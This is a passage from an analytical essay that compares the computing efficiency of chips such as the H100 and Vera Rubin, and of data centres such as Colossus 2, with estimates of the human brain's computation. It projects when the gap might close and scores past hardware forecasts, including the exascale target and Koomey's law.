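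In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only about 23% more efficient than the H100. In 8-bit arithmetic it is 2.7 times as efficient, because Nvidia gave it 4.4 times as much 8-bit speed as 16-bit speed, where the H100 has twice as much. Carlsmith's brain figures assume 8-bit operations, so the 8-bit column is the right one to use:

| Brain (FLOP/s) | Gap to Rubin | Years at 1.57 | Years at 2.06 | Years at 2.6 |
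|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | chip 15 times ahead | passed | passed | passed |
| 10^15 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 10^17 | 660 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |
| 10^18 | 6,600 | 19.9 | 26.1 | 33.0 |

Counting from 2026, the central figure now puts the closing of the gap between 2030 and 2033. Part of the change from the first table comes from switching to 8 bits, which halves the gap. Starting from the H100's 8-bit efficiency in 2023, with a doubling time of 2.06 years, gives a date of about 2031 or 2032, almost the same as the projection from Rubin.

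That agreement is partly luck. A 2.7-fold gain is 1.4 doublings, which took three or four years, depending on whether the count starts at the H100's launch in 2022 or its wide use a year later. Each doubling therefore took 2.1 to 2.8 years. Some of the gain came from giving 8-bit arithmetic a bigger share of the chip. Epoch's figure of 40% a year includes gains from shorter formats, and moving to 4 bits will not help if the brain's work needs 8. The 2.6-year column is therefore the safer choice for the longer projections.

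If 4 bits of precision are enough, the gap at 10^15 is a factor of 3.3, which closes in three and a half years if performance per watt grows 40% a year.

These are still peak speeds for a bare chip. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs with their processors and switches, and allocates up to 227 kilowatts to each rack. A rack's peak 8-bit speed is 1.26 × 10^18 operations per second, or 5.6 × 10^12 per joule. Applying the same allowances as for the H100 (a factor of 1.14 for other computing equipment, 1.4 for cooling and power losses, and 20 to 70% utilisation) leaves 0.7 to 2.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. Using the estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain, the gap is then a factor of 21 to 72. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the gap would close in 9 to 13 years, between 2035 and 2039.

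(Nvidia also advertises a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and 700 exaFLOP/s of 8-bit computing, or 7 × 10^12 FLOP/J. That looks better than a single rack, which is suspicious. The speed is just 40,000 times the peak of one GPU, while the site fits so many GPUs into 100 megawatts by managing their power below the maximum. They probably can't all run at peak speed at once.)

### Which input matters most

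Raising the brain figure from 10^15 to 10^17 delays the projected date by almost 14 years if performance per watt grows 40% a year, whichever chip the forecast starts from. The four brain figures in the table give dates ranging from several years ago to 2052.

Changing the doubling time from 1.57 to 2.6 years makes any wait about 1.7 times as long. This delays Rubin's date by less than three years if the brain figure is 10^15 FLOP/s, but by 13 years if it is 10^18, about as much as a hundredfold increase in the brain figure would. A projection based on a high brain figure therefore also depends heavily on the growth rate and on whether growth can continue for that long.

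Better data on chips would do little to narrow this range, because the disagreement over Rubin's power shifts the projected date by nine months, compared with decades for the disagreement over the brain.

### The million-fold claim

A much larger gap often appears in popular articles. NIST's article on brain-inspired computing sets its exaFLOP/s brain against the Frontier supercomputer, which needs 20 megawatts for the same speed, a million times as much power. The division is correct:

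- Brain: 10^18 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^16 FLOP/J
- Frontier: 10^18 ÷ (2 × 10^7) = 5 × 10^10 FLOP/J

But the claim combines a high estimate for the brain with a machine doing FP64 arithmetic, which nobody thinks the brain needs. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Comparison | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|
| Brain at 10^18, Frontier in FP64 | 1,000,000 |
| Brain at 10^18, H100 in FP16 | 36,000 |
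| Brain at 10^15, H100 in FP16 | 36 |
| Brain at 10^15, Rubin in 8-bit | 6.6 |
| Brain at 10^15, Rubin as delivered in a data centre | 21–72 |

Most of the variation in the gap comes from the thousandfold change in the brain figure. Switching from Frontier to the H100 changes the gap by a factor of 28, mostly because the H100 figure uses fewer bits per number and counts the peak performance of a bare chip instead of the performance of a whole machine in operation. The last row corrects for counting only the bare chip.

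The article also compares the power that machines and brains use on the same task, which avoids FLOP altogether. By its figures, systems able to beat the best human Go player use tens of thousands of watts, while the player's brain uses 20, a gap of a thousand times or more. Comparing finished work is a better method, but this example doesn't measure efficiency cleanly, because the machine played better than the human and the human's brain was also doing a great deal besides playing Go.

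### The performance gap

If power is not limited, a single chip already comes close to matching the brain. An H100's peak 8-bit speed is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, twice the central estimate for the brain, so three H100s would be enough at 20% utilisation. One Vera Rubin rack exceeds 10^18 operations per second at its peak.

The largest AI data centre by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that it has the capacity of 1.475 million H100s and 1,246 megawatts of power for computing equipment, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives an August 2026 estimate of 1.112 million H100s, or 2.20 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. At the same rate per H100, 1.475 million would perform 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second.

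| Brain (FLOP/s) | H100s needed at peak | Colossus 2 at peak ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1 | 290 million |
| 10^15 | 1 | 2.9 million |
| 10^17 | 51 | 29,000 |
| 10^18 | 505 | 2,900 |
| 10^22 (electrical simulation) | 5 million | 0.29 |
| 10^25 (chemical simulation) | 5 billion | 0.0003 |

Only the detailed simulations are out of reach, and the uncertainty in the power estimate doesn't change this. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in November, and puts its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. A factor of 1.4 is negligible beside a ratio of 2,900. But the ratios compare only operation counts. A site with 2.9 million times the brain's operations can do the thinking of 2.9 million people only if its software uses those operations as well as a brain would.

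If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, the same site is 2.9 million times as fast but uses 62 million times as much power. The brain is therefore 21 times as efficient, before any allowance for cooling or idle chips.

Most of Colossus 2's computing capacity comes from more chips and more power. Colossus 1, the record-holder in September 2024, had the capacity of 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 122 megawatts with their servers and networking. Colossus 2 has almost 15 times that capacity on about 10 times the power, and better chips account for the remaining factor of 1.4.

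Across successive record-holding sites, efficiency contributes somewhat more to the growth in computing. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for site power has doubled every ten. Over three years, those rates would multiply computing by 35 and power by 12, so efficiency would rise by a factor of about 3. It would double every 1.9 years, close to Epoch's rate for chips, although the two records do not always belong to the same site. New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana, draws about 1.27 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, about 50% more than Colossus 2.

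A seven-month doubling time is a poor basis for a long forecast. At that rate, computing performance would reach the 10^25 FLOP/s needed for a chemical simulation in about seven years. By then, if power kept doubling every ten months, the largest site would need about 370 gigawatts, or roughly 24 times the combined IT power of all 99 data centres that Epoch tracks today. Even a simulation that needs 10^22 FLOP/s is too large for any site now under construction. It would take 5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion, the largest site that Epoch expects by January 2028, would have the capacity of 3.7 million.

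### What the electricity costs

A machine that uses 10,000 times as much power as the brain draws 200 kilowatts, slightly less than one Vera Rubin rack. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

200 kW × $0.10 = $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a brain's 20 watts would cost a fifth of a cent an hour, so even a machine that needs 10,000 times as much power would use only $20 of electricity an hour. That is less than an hour of many professionals' time costs in a rich country, and the machine can work all night.

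The likely ratio is also much smaller. At a Rubin data centre's efficiency, 10^15 operations per second takes 410 to 1,440 watts, which costs 4 to 14 cents an hour. The electricity would cost $4 to $14 an hour at 10^17 operations per second, and $41 to $144 at 10^18. It becomes a serious obstacle to replacing human work only at the top of this range.

Hardware costs far more than the electricity to run it. In August 2026, Epoch put the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts of IT power. Its electricity over five years, an assumed working life for the chips, comes to:

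1. Cooling and losses raise 946 megawatts to about 1,324, using Epoch's default factor of 1.4.
2. Data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch. At 70%, the site would draw 927 megawatts.
3. Over five years that is about 41 billion kilowatt-hours, or $4.1 billion at 10 cents each.

The electricity costs about a ninth as much as the site. It would have to cost 88 cents per kilowatt-hour before the two were equal. (Colossus 2 gets power from its own gas turbines, so its real price may be quite different from 10 cents, but it is hardly likely to be nine times as high.)

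Doubling the chips' efficiency, with their price and speed unchanged, would therefore save only about 5% of the total cost, while doubling the computing per dollar of hardware would save several times as much. For an owner who can get as much electricity as they want, the price of chips is a better guide than the efficiency gap to when machines will be competitive with people.

### When the efficiency gap matters

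Many data center owners can't get as much power as they want. If a site's grid connection is fixed, doubling efficiency doubles the computing it can do, which is worth much more than the saving on electricity. xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to power Colossus 2 quickly, which suggests the wait for power mattered more to the company than the price.

Nvidia sells software for this problem. Operators usually reserve enough power for each rack's worst case, but most racks use less most of the time. The software moves the unused allowance to other racks, and operators can run the GPUs below their maximum power, where they do more work per joule. Using warmer cooling water also saves power because it needs less refrigeration. Nvidia claims that these measures together fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power supply, though computing rises by less than 40% because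 the GPUs do not all run at full speed.

A robot that carries its own computer has a much tighter limit on power. Suppose it has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and a chip as efficient as Rubin, running at 20 to 70% of its peak. If the brain's computation is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, matching it would take 190 to 660 watts, which would drain the battery in 3 to 11 hours even if the robot never moved. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the battery would last two to six minutes. The same battery could run a 20-watt computer for 100 hours. The robot could instead send its data to a distant computer, but it would then need a reliable connection, and the delay would make it harder to keep its balance.

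Implants have the strictest limit, because their heat goes into living tissue. Adding 20 watts inside the skull would double the heat produced there. An implant that matched the brain's computation would therefore need hardware considerably more efficient than the brain, so closing the gap in the tables would not be enough.

### What the comparison leaves out

The tables compare the energy needed to run a brain and a machine. But a brain also learns on its 20 watts, while developers usually train an AI model first, in a separate run that uses far more energy. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so a brain uses roughly 1.9 × 10^10 joules (5,300 kilowatt-hours) between birth and educated adulthood. If Colossus 2 spent 100 days on one training run at full power, it would use 1.5 × 10^16 joules, including cooling. That is 800,000 times as much, so the gap for learning is again close to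 a million-fold.

Training a model and raising a person are not quite equivalent. A developer can copy a trained model using almost no energy, while every person has to learn to read separately. Once 800,000 copies were each doing one person's work, the training energy per copy would be no higher than the energy used in a human upbringing. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the 30-year figure leaves out the energy evolution used. The length of the imaginary training run is also a budget choice, so it can't be used to estimate how little energy learning could take.

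FLOP/J projections also leave out memory. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so a program that needed one byte for each would need at least 100 terabytes. A Rubin GPU has 0.288 terabytes of fast memory. Holding 100 terabytes would take about 350 GPUs, or nearly five racks, which would have thousands of times more arithmetic speed than the central brain figure requires. A program that matches human abilities may need far less than a byte per synapse. If it does need that much, memory will determine the size of the machine, and the projected date will be too early.

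Better algorithms would have the opposite effect. If programmers kept finding ways to do a task with fewer operations, progress in software would add to progress in hardware:

1 ÷ combined doubling time = 1 ÷ hardware doubling time + 1 ÷ software halving time

If hardware efficiency doubles every 2.06 years and the number of operations needed halves every three years (an invented rate), the combined doubling time is 1.2 years. Rubin's gap at 10^15 would then close in 3.3 years instead of 5.6.

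Some methods use no conventional arithmetic. The NIST article describes "race logic", in which a circuit represents a number by when a signal arrives. To find the shortest route across a map, engineers lay out a circuit like the map and send signals down all the paths at once. The first signal to arrive has taken the shortest route, and the circuit stops the others to save energy. Each wire changes state at most once, whereas an ordinary processor would switch many wires repeatedly to add and compare distances. Race logic circuits perform no FLOPs, so progress in such circuits would not appear in a FLOP/J series.

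## Testing the projection against past forecasts

Several forecasts like those in the last section are now old enough to check. The hardware that Moravec expected for $1,000 arrived on time, but the hardware that Kurzweil expected for that price is at least a decade late. The first exascale supercomputer came seven years after the date the US government had asked about, but it used almost exactly as much power as the government wanted. The worst errors came from assuming that a period of fast growth would last longer than it did.

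### Brain-equivalent computers for $1,000

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's performance at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) and predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2019. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected this by about 2020.

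Graphics cards are the cheapest source of arithmetic for a home computer. Nvidia's RTX 3080 sold for $699 at its 2020 launch and peaked at about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in FP32 and 2.4 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second. At that price, $1,000 bought 3.4 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second.

| Forecast | Operations per second for $1,000 | Date | Outcome in 2020, in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | 10^14 | before 2030 | reached |
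| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10^16 | 2019 | 59 times short |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 10^16 | about 2020 | 29 times short |

In FP32, Kurzweil's forecasts fall short by factors of about 470 and 230. The computer needed to run the card might double the price, but that wouldn't change any of the verdicts.

Measured in 8-bit operations, Kurzweil's forecast was too high by five or six doublings, so at two years per doubling the computer he predicted would arrive in the early 2030s. Even that may be optimistic, because the RTX 5080 of 2025, at $999, gave only about a third more computing per dollar than the RTX 3080. Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. He expected them to reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

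Moravec succeeded mainly because he chose a brain figure 200 times lower than Kurzweil's first one. He also allowed a margin for error. Grace (2015) found that Moravec's curve reached the human level around 2020, and that computing in 2015 cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, compared with the $1 the curve implied. His success also depends on counting a graphics card's operations as instructions. An ordinary desktop processor of 2020 ran at less than a million MIPS, which is less than a hundredth of what he predicted.

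His nearer forecast was correct without any such allowance. He thought the largest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match the brain "a decade hence", and in 2008 Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, ran at 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 30 times the 100 million MIPS he thought necessary, which Grace's method converts to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

These forecasts are all about cost, and none sets a limit on power. The RTX 3080 draws 320 watts, as much as 16 brains.

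### Two trend lines from 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom's report on brain emulation for the Future of Humanity Institute gives two dates for most levels of detail, one based on the price trend of ordinary computers and one based on supercomputers. It projects that the 10^18 FLOP/s needed for a spiking network would be available for $1 million in 2042 on the ordinary-computer trend and in 2019 on the supercomputer trend.

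The second date doesn't follow from their own formula, which starts from Roadrunner's price of about $100 million and assumes a tenfold gain every 3.7 years:

MFLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((year − 2008) ÷ 3.7)

Buying 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million requires 10^6 MFLOP/s per dollar, which the formula predicts for 2026. With a budget of $100 million, the formula gives 2019, so the table apparently uses Roadrunner's price instead of the $1 million in the heading.

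Both versions can be scored:

- **$100 million in 2019.** Ten thousand of Nvidia's V100 chips, at very roughly $10,000 each, would have supplied 10^18 FLOP/s in FP16. In FP64 the forecast failed. Frontier reached that speed in 2022 and cost about $600 million.
- **$1 million in 2026.** Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply 6 × 10^16 8-bit operations per second for each million dollars, buildings included. That is 16 times too little.

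The trend for ordinary computers proved too low. It implies about 1.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2025, while the RTX 5080 graphics card offered 56 billion in FP32. The supercomputer formula gives 400 billion for the same year, so the actual figure fell between two projections that were 250 times apart. Sandberg and Bostrom had noted that scientists could benefit from chips built for computer games, and those chips are largely why performance exceeded the trend for ordinary computers.

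They also fitted the speed of the 500th machine on the TOP500, which was 9 teraFLOP/s (9 × 10^12 FLOP/s) in June 2008 and was growing tenfold every 3.92 years. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about 450 petaFLOP/s. The actual speed was 2.857 petaFLOP/s, about 150 times lower. Growth had been very regular from 1993 to 2006, and they noted that this had made short-term predictions reliable. They also warned that growth in the number of processors might soon be limited by energy, cooling and space.

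### The exascale target

DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked in 2007 what technologies engineers would need to build an exaFLOP/s computer by 2015. Peter Kogge, who led the resulting study, wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that this deadline allowed half the time the previous thousandfold advance had taken. In September 2008, his group called current trends "insufficient" to reach that speed in the next five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*.

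That was correct. Frontier became the first machine on the TOP500 to pass an exaFLOP/s in 2022, nearly 14 years later.

The study's estimates of power were less accurate. *Exascale Research* (2011), a white paper, describes a design based on the technology forecast for 2015, with little memory, no caches and no error correction. It would draw nearly 70 megawatts. When Kogge included such details, the estimate rose to more than 400 megawatts. The most efficient supercomputer of 2015 achieved 7.03 billion FLOP/J. At that efficiency, an exaFLOP/s would require 142 megawatts. The two estimates were about half and nearly three times that figure.

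DARPA's target was to run at 1 exaFLOP/s on 20 megawatts, or 50 billion FLOP/J. When Frontier first appeared on the TOP500 list, it ran at 1.102 exaFLOP/s on 21.1 megawatts, or 52 billion FLOP/J. Titan, also at Oak Ridge, reached 2.14 billion FLOP/J in November 2012. Efficiency therefore rose 24-fold in nine and a half years, doubling about every 2.1 years.

In *Trends in Energy-Efficient Computing*, Subramaniam, Saunders and colleagues fitted a trend to the average efficiency of the top five machines on each of eight Green500 lists, from June 2009 to November 2012. They predicted 6.93 billion FLOP/J for 2020; the target was 7.2 times higher. A single machine passed the predicted level in 2015, and the leader in November 2020 reached 26.2 billion FLOP/J.

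They had fitted a straight line to the efficiency itself and not to its logarithm, so they were assuming that efficiency would rise by the same *amount* every six months:

efficiency (billion FLOP/J) = 0.035 + 0.287 × list number

The line gives 6.93 for list 24, published in November 2020, and it fits the data well, with an R² of 0.96. But the paper also fits a line to energy per operation, the reciprocal of the same data, with an R² of 0.91. That line reaches zero between the eighth and ninth lists, which implies that the five most energy-efficient supercomputers would have needed no energy by June 2013.

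An exponential curve would have failed too. From the first list to the eighth, the straight line rises from 0.32 to 2.33 billion FLOP/J, equivalent to doubling every 1.2 years. Continued to November 2020, that rate gives about 220 billion FLOP/J, eight times the actual figure.

Wu-chun Feng, a co-founder of the Green500 and one of the paper's authors, was aware of the problem. EnterpriseTech's *Wu Feng Analyzes Green500 Data to Find a Path to Exascale Computing* (2013) reports his estimates of the power an exaFLOP/s machine would need if it were as efficient as each list's winner. The estimate fell from nearly 3,000 megawatts in 2007 to about 500 in 2012. He joked that, extrapolating from the data up to 2011, "we would have been generating power by 2018!" After 2011 the curve flattened, apparently towards a floor of about 450 megawatts.

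That floor didn't exist either, since Frontier got below 20 megawatts per exaFLOP/s within ten years. The flat Green500 record since 2024 is similarly weak evidence of a permanent limit, although this time the obvious cause is that chipmakers have lost interest in FP64.

### Clock speed and leakage

The semiconductor industry used to publish a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds of about 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 and nearly 29 in 2016, with supply voltages of 0.6 and 0.4 volts. PC processors ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz in 2010 and only slightly faster in 2016, and they still used roughly one volt.

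The roadmap allowed leakage current to rise about 300-fold between 2001 and 2010, to 3 microamperes per micrometre of transistor width, in exchange for fast transistors at low voltage. Chipmakers were unwilling to accept that much leakage. Intel's 45-nanometre transistors of 2007 leaked about 0.1 microamperes per micrometre at one volt.

The roadmap was too cautious about size. It expected the 45-nanometre generation in 2010, but Intel was selling such chips by the end of 2007. Working from the same information, the industry's experts were too pessimistic about how quickly transistors would shrink and far too optimistic about how fast they would run. Success with one trend doesn't guarantee success with another, even if the two have moved together so far.

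### How a good fit hides a break

Koomey and colleagues described a doubling of computations per kilowatt-hour about every year and a half as the long-term industry trend, and in 2011 they thought that even faster improvement was "within our grasp". Their data already contained the slowdown to 2.6 years that Koomey later found. Over 25 years, from 2000 to 2025, the two rates give:

- 25 ÷ 1.57 = 15.9 doublings, a 62,000-fold gain
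- 25 ÷ 2.6 = 9.6 doublings, a 780-fold gain

The first forecast is about 80 times the second. For an outcome after 2011 there is the Green500, whose record rose from 2.5 billion FLOP/J in November 2012 to 73.3 in November 2026. That is a 29-fold gain, while a 1.57-year doubling time predicts 480-fold. (FP64 has done worse than other formats in recent years, so this overstates the general shortfall.)

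Fitting a single line makes a slowdown hard to see because an ordinary regression treats each point's distance from the line as a temporary, random error. A run of points below the line therefore looks like chance variation that should soon reverse. If the shortfall is permanent, the forecast should start from the latest machine, because the line is already too high at the start of the forecast.

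### Treating progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, make the second assumption and work out how large the errors should be. They write *y* for the logarithm of a technology's cost, and suppose that each year it changes by a steady drift μ plus a random shock:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

The shocks have a standard deviation *K*, and they accumulate. A bad year lowers every later value, and the technology does not tend to return to its earlier trend.

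The forecaster estimates μ as the average change over the last *m* years, which depends only on the first and last values. The forecast for τ years ahead is then the latest value plus τ times that average. If the shocks are independent, its expected squared error is approximately:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot reduce. The second comes from a small error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. The table gives the square root of the bracket, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock.

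| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 16 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with actual costs. They had cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. Using only the previous five annual changes for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of fast and slow improvement tend to cluster. Adding a correlation parameter, θ = 0.63, made the formula match the data.

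Dropping the technologies that had not improved probably makes the results look a little better than they should, since a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Even so, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

#### A ten-year interval for performance per watt

The method can put an interval around the projections in the last section. Take the 2.6-year doubling time, which rests on about 16 years of data (2000 to 2016), and project ten years ahead from 2026:

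1. The drift is ln 2 ÷ 2.6 = 0.267 a year, so the central forecast is a gain of e^2.67, or 14-fold.
2. Faster-improving technologies are also more erratic. Across their sample, Farmer and Lafond find K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the annual rate of improvement, which here gives 0.22.
3. With the correlation included, the variance is K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²). For m = 16 and τ = 10, this is 0.0496 × 29.1 = 1.44, and its square root is 1.20.
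4. With so few years of data, a 95% interval extends 2.13 standard deviations either way, a factor of e^2.56 ≈ 13.

The gain by 2036 is therefore 14-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.1-fold to about 190-fold. The middle half of the distribution runs from 6-fold to 33-fold. Applied to Rubin, this gives a probability that each efficiency gap closes by 2036:

| Gap | Factor needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
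| Brain at 10^15, bare chip at peak | 6.6 | 74% |
| Brain at 10^15, data centre at 70% utilisation | 21 | 38% |
| Brain at 10^15, data centre at 20% utilisation | 72 | 10% |
| Brain at 10^17, bare chip at peak | 660 | under 1% |

The weakest input is *K*, which comes from prices. Prices depend on markets as well as engineering, so efficiency may well be steadier than prices. Halving *K* narrows the 95% interval to between 4-fold and 52-fold. The calculation also assumes that the rate measured up to 2016 still holds, and it does not account for physical limits.

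The same method would have produced an interval that included Koomey's slowdown, but the interval would have been too wide to be much help in planning. A forecaster in 2000 with 54 years of data and a 1.57-year doubling time would have predicted a 62,000-fold gain by 2025, with a 95% interval from about 170-fold to 22 million-fold. The slower rate gives a 780-fold gain, which is well inside that interval.

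Wright's law may not provide an independent check on the projection. The law, also called the experience curve, relates a technology's cost to the total number of units ever made instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods on the same data and found that in the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size, so both can easily be wrong even when they agree on a date.

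### Why the trend lasted

Steady exponential growth in computing performance can depend on a large increase in research effort, so extending the trend also means forecasting research budgets. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. At that rate, keeping up the same pace of doubling for another 20 years would require nearly quadrupling the number of researchers.

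The effort was partly a response to the trend itself. Koomey and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's argument that Moore's law was to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy, since engineers used it as the benchmark for their rate of innovation. According to Moravec, companies that wanted to grow tried to beat the expected pace, and those that fell behind lost business. The makers of lenses, chemicals and machine tools then learned from the roadmap what their customers would need, and when.

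A shared target is a good explanation for the steady growth in the number of transistors, which the industry was aiming at. It explains Koomey's law less well, because nobody had published an efficiency trend to aim at until about 2009. The 20-megawatt exascale target is a better example for efficiency, since the US Department of Energy paid chipmakers for research towards it. However, a shared target can't overcome physical limits, and the industry never reached the clock speeds targeted in the roadmap.

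New methods also kept replacing ones that had reached their limits. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress would soon end. As Moravec recounts, the details were approaching the wavelength of the light that printed them, and the transistors contained so few impurity atoms that chance variation threatened to ruin most of them. Chips would also soon produce too much heat. Within a few years, manufacturers had adopted shorter wavelengths, a more precise way of implanting impurities, lower voltages and better insulators. Many of these solutions had already existed in research laboratories, but engineers busy perfecting the current process had barely noticed them.

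Moravec expected this to happen again. He thought that by about 2008 chips would include a growing number of components that switch by quantum interference, and that these would gradually replace ordinary transistors. They never did, and the computing power he predicted came from ordinary transistors in graphics chips.

### Kurzweil's argument from successive technologies

Kurzweil treats the replacement of old methods as a general law. He argues that computing has passed through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached its limits. As each one slowed, pressure grew to find a successor, which then took over. In his account, the combined curve keeps rising exponentially even though the individual curves flatten, so the limits of silicon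 chips are weak evidence about the limits of computing. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue more modestly that computing improved at a fairly stable pace through several changes of basic principle, so the eventual replacement of today's technology is no strong reason to expect a break in the trend. They thought growth was more likely to end because of weaker demand, rising factory costs or longer development times.

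The history shows that the trend can continue after one technology ends, but it is weaker evidence that a successor will always arrive in time. Five technologies provide only four transitions, and people compiled the list afterwards from technologies that had succeeded. The transistor existed for about a decade before it displaced the tube, and the integrated circuit was built from transistors that manufacturers already knew how to make. A forecaster counting on a sixth technology should be able to name one at a similar stage of development.

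The early part of the curve is also in dispute. Moravec's data show a thousandfold gain in computing per dollar between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus's data, as Sandberg and Bostrom plot them, are nearly flat until about 1940 and then climb. If Nordhaus is right, the exponential trend began with electronics, and two of Kurzweil's five technologies are not part of it.

The best test so far came when voltages stopped falling, which removed much of the benefit of shrinking transistors. By Kurzweil's reasoning, that pressure should have produced a successor to CMOS. More than 20 years later, nearly all processors still use CMOS, and their efficiency has grown more slowly. Kurzweil could fairly answer that accelerators and shorter number formats did much of what a new technology would have done, but these are better ways of using CMOS, and each gives a one-time gain.

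### Tests for a new forecast

A forecaster should first fit the recent data separately. Sandberg and Bostrom did this for computing per dollar, using 20-year windows, and found three groups of results, with doubling times of about 1.3, 2.6 and 1.1 years. They used a middle value, which hides the fact that the rate had already changed by more than a factor of two. If the last ten years give a different rate from the whole series, the forecaster should use the recent rate and report the forecast from the whole series as a sensitivity check.

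Another test is to predict the last decade or so using only earlier data. The first Green500 leader, in 2007, achieved 357 million FLOP/J, according to eWeek's *Top 25 Most Energy Efficient Supercomputers*, and the leader in the summer of 2015 achieved 7.03 billion, which is a doubling every 1.8 years. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about 550 billion FLOP/J, seven times the actual record. A projection for the next 11 years should therefore allow for an error just as large.

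Finally, write down in advance what would count as a break. Two growth rates drift apart in proportion to time, while accumulated shocks grow only with its square root, so the difference eventually shows. It reaches twice the size of the noise after roughly:

years = (2 × 0.31 ÷ difference in annual log growth)²

The 0.31 is the *K* of 0.22 from the ten-year projection, enlarged because good and bad years come in runs. By this formula, telling a 1.57-year doubling time from a 2.6-year one takes about 12 years, so it is not surprising that nobody noticed the slowdown of 2000 until well after 2009. A complete standstill after growth of 40% a year would show in three or four years. Telling 40% a year from a 2.6-year doubling time would take more than 70 years, or about 20 if the noise is half as large, so the dates these two rates imply will probably pass before forecasters agree on which rate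 is right.

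## How far conventional silicon can go

Conventional silicon chips could probably become 150 to 300 times as efficient as they are now before they reach physical limits. Twenty watts would then supply more than 20 times the central estimate of the brain's computing, 10^15 8-bit operations per second, but only about a quarter of the high estimate, 10^17. These figures follow from the 2023 model by Ho and colleagues, which is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. Manufacturers' published plans would deliver only a small part of this improvement.

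### The energy used by one operation

A conventional chip uses energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires that connect them. Ho and colleagues add the two together:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × V²)

For each input, they chose a range from the best value that seemed physically possible to one near the industry's current plans. They then drew values at random from each range, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The ranges are for 4-bit numbers because they wanted to estimate an optimistic ceiling.

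| Input | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (J) | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 |
| Transistors switched per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (F/m) | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Length of each wire (nm) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The figure of 30 switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which need at least 368 transistors, though clever design might reduce that to 300. About a tenth of the transistors in a typical chip switch in each cycle, and a tenth of 300 is 30. Each switch is assumed to charge at least one wire, so the number of switches and the number of wires charged have the same range.

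The worst case of 3,000 allows for control circuits, and the H100 has many of them. With 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz, it has 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes in a cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors work on FP16, that is about ten times as many as the multipliers alone should need.

### Why a switch needs more than the Landauer limit

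A transistor stores a bit behind an energy barrier, and heat occasionally pushes the bit over it. The probability of this is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At the Landauer limit, E = kT ln 2, the probability is one half, so the stored value is random.

If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. To keep errors down to one a year, the probability of an error must be about 2 × 10^-27 per switch:

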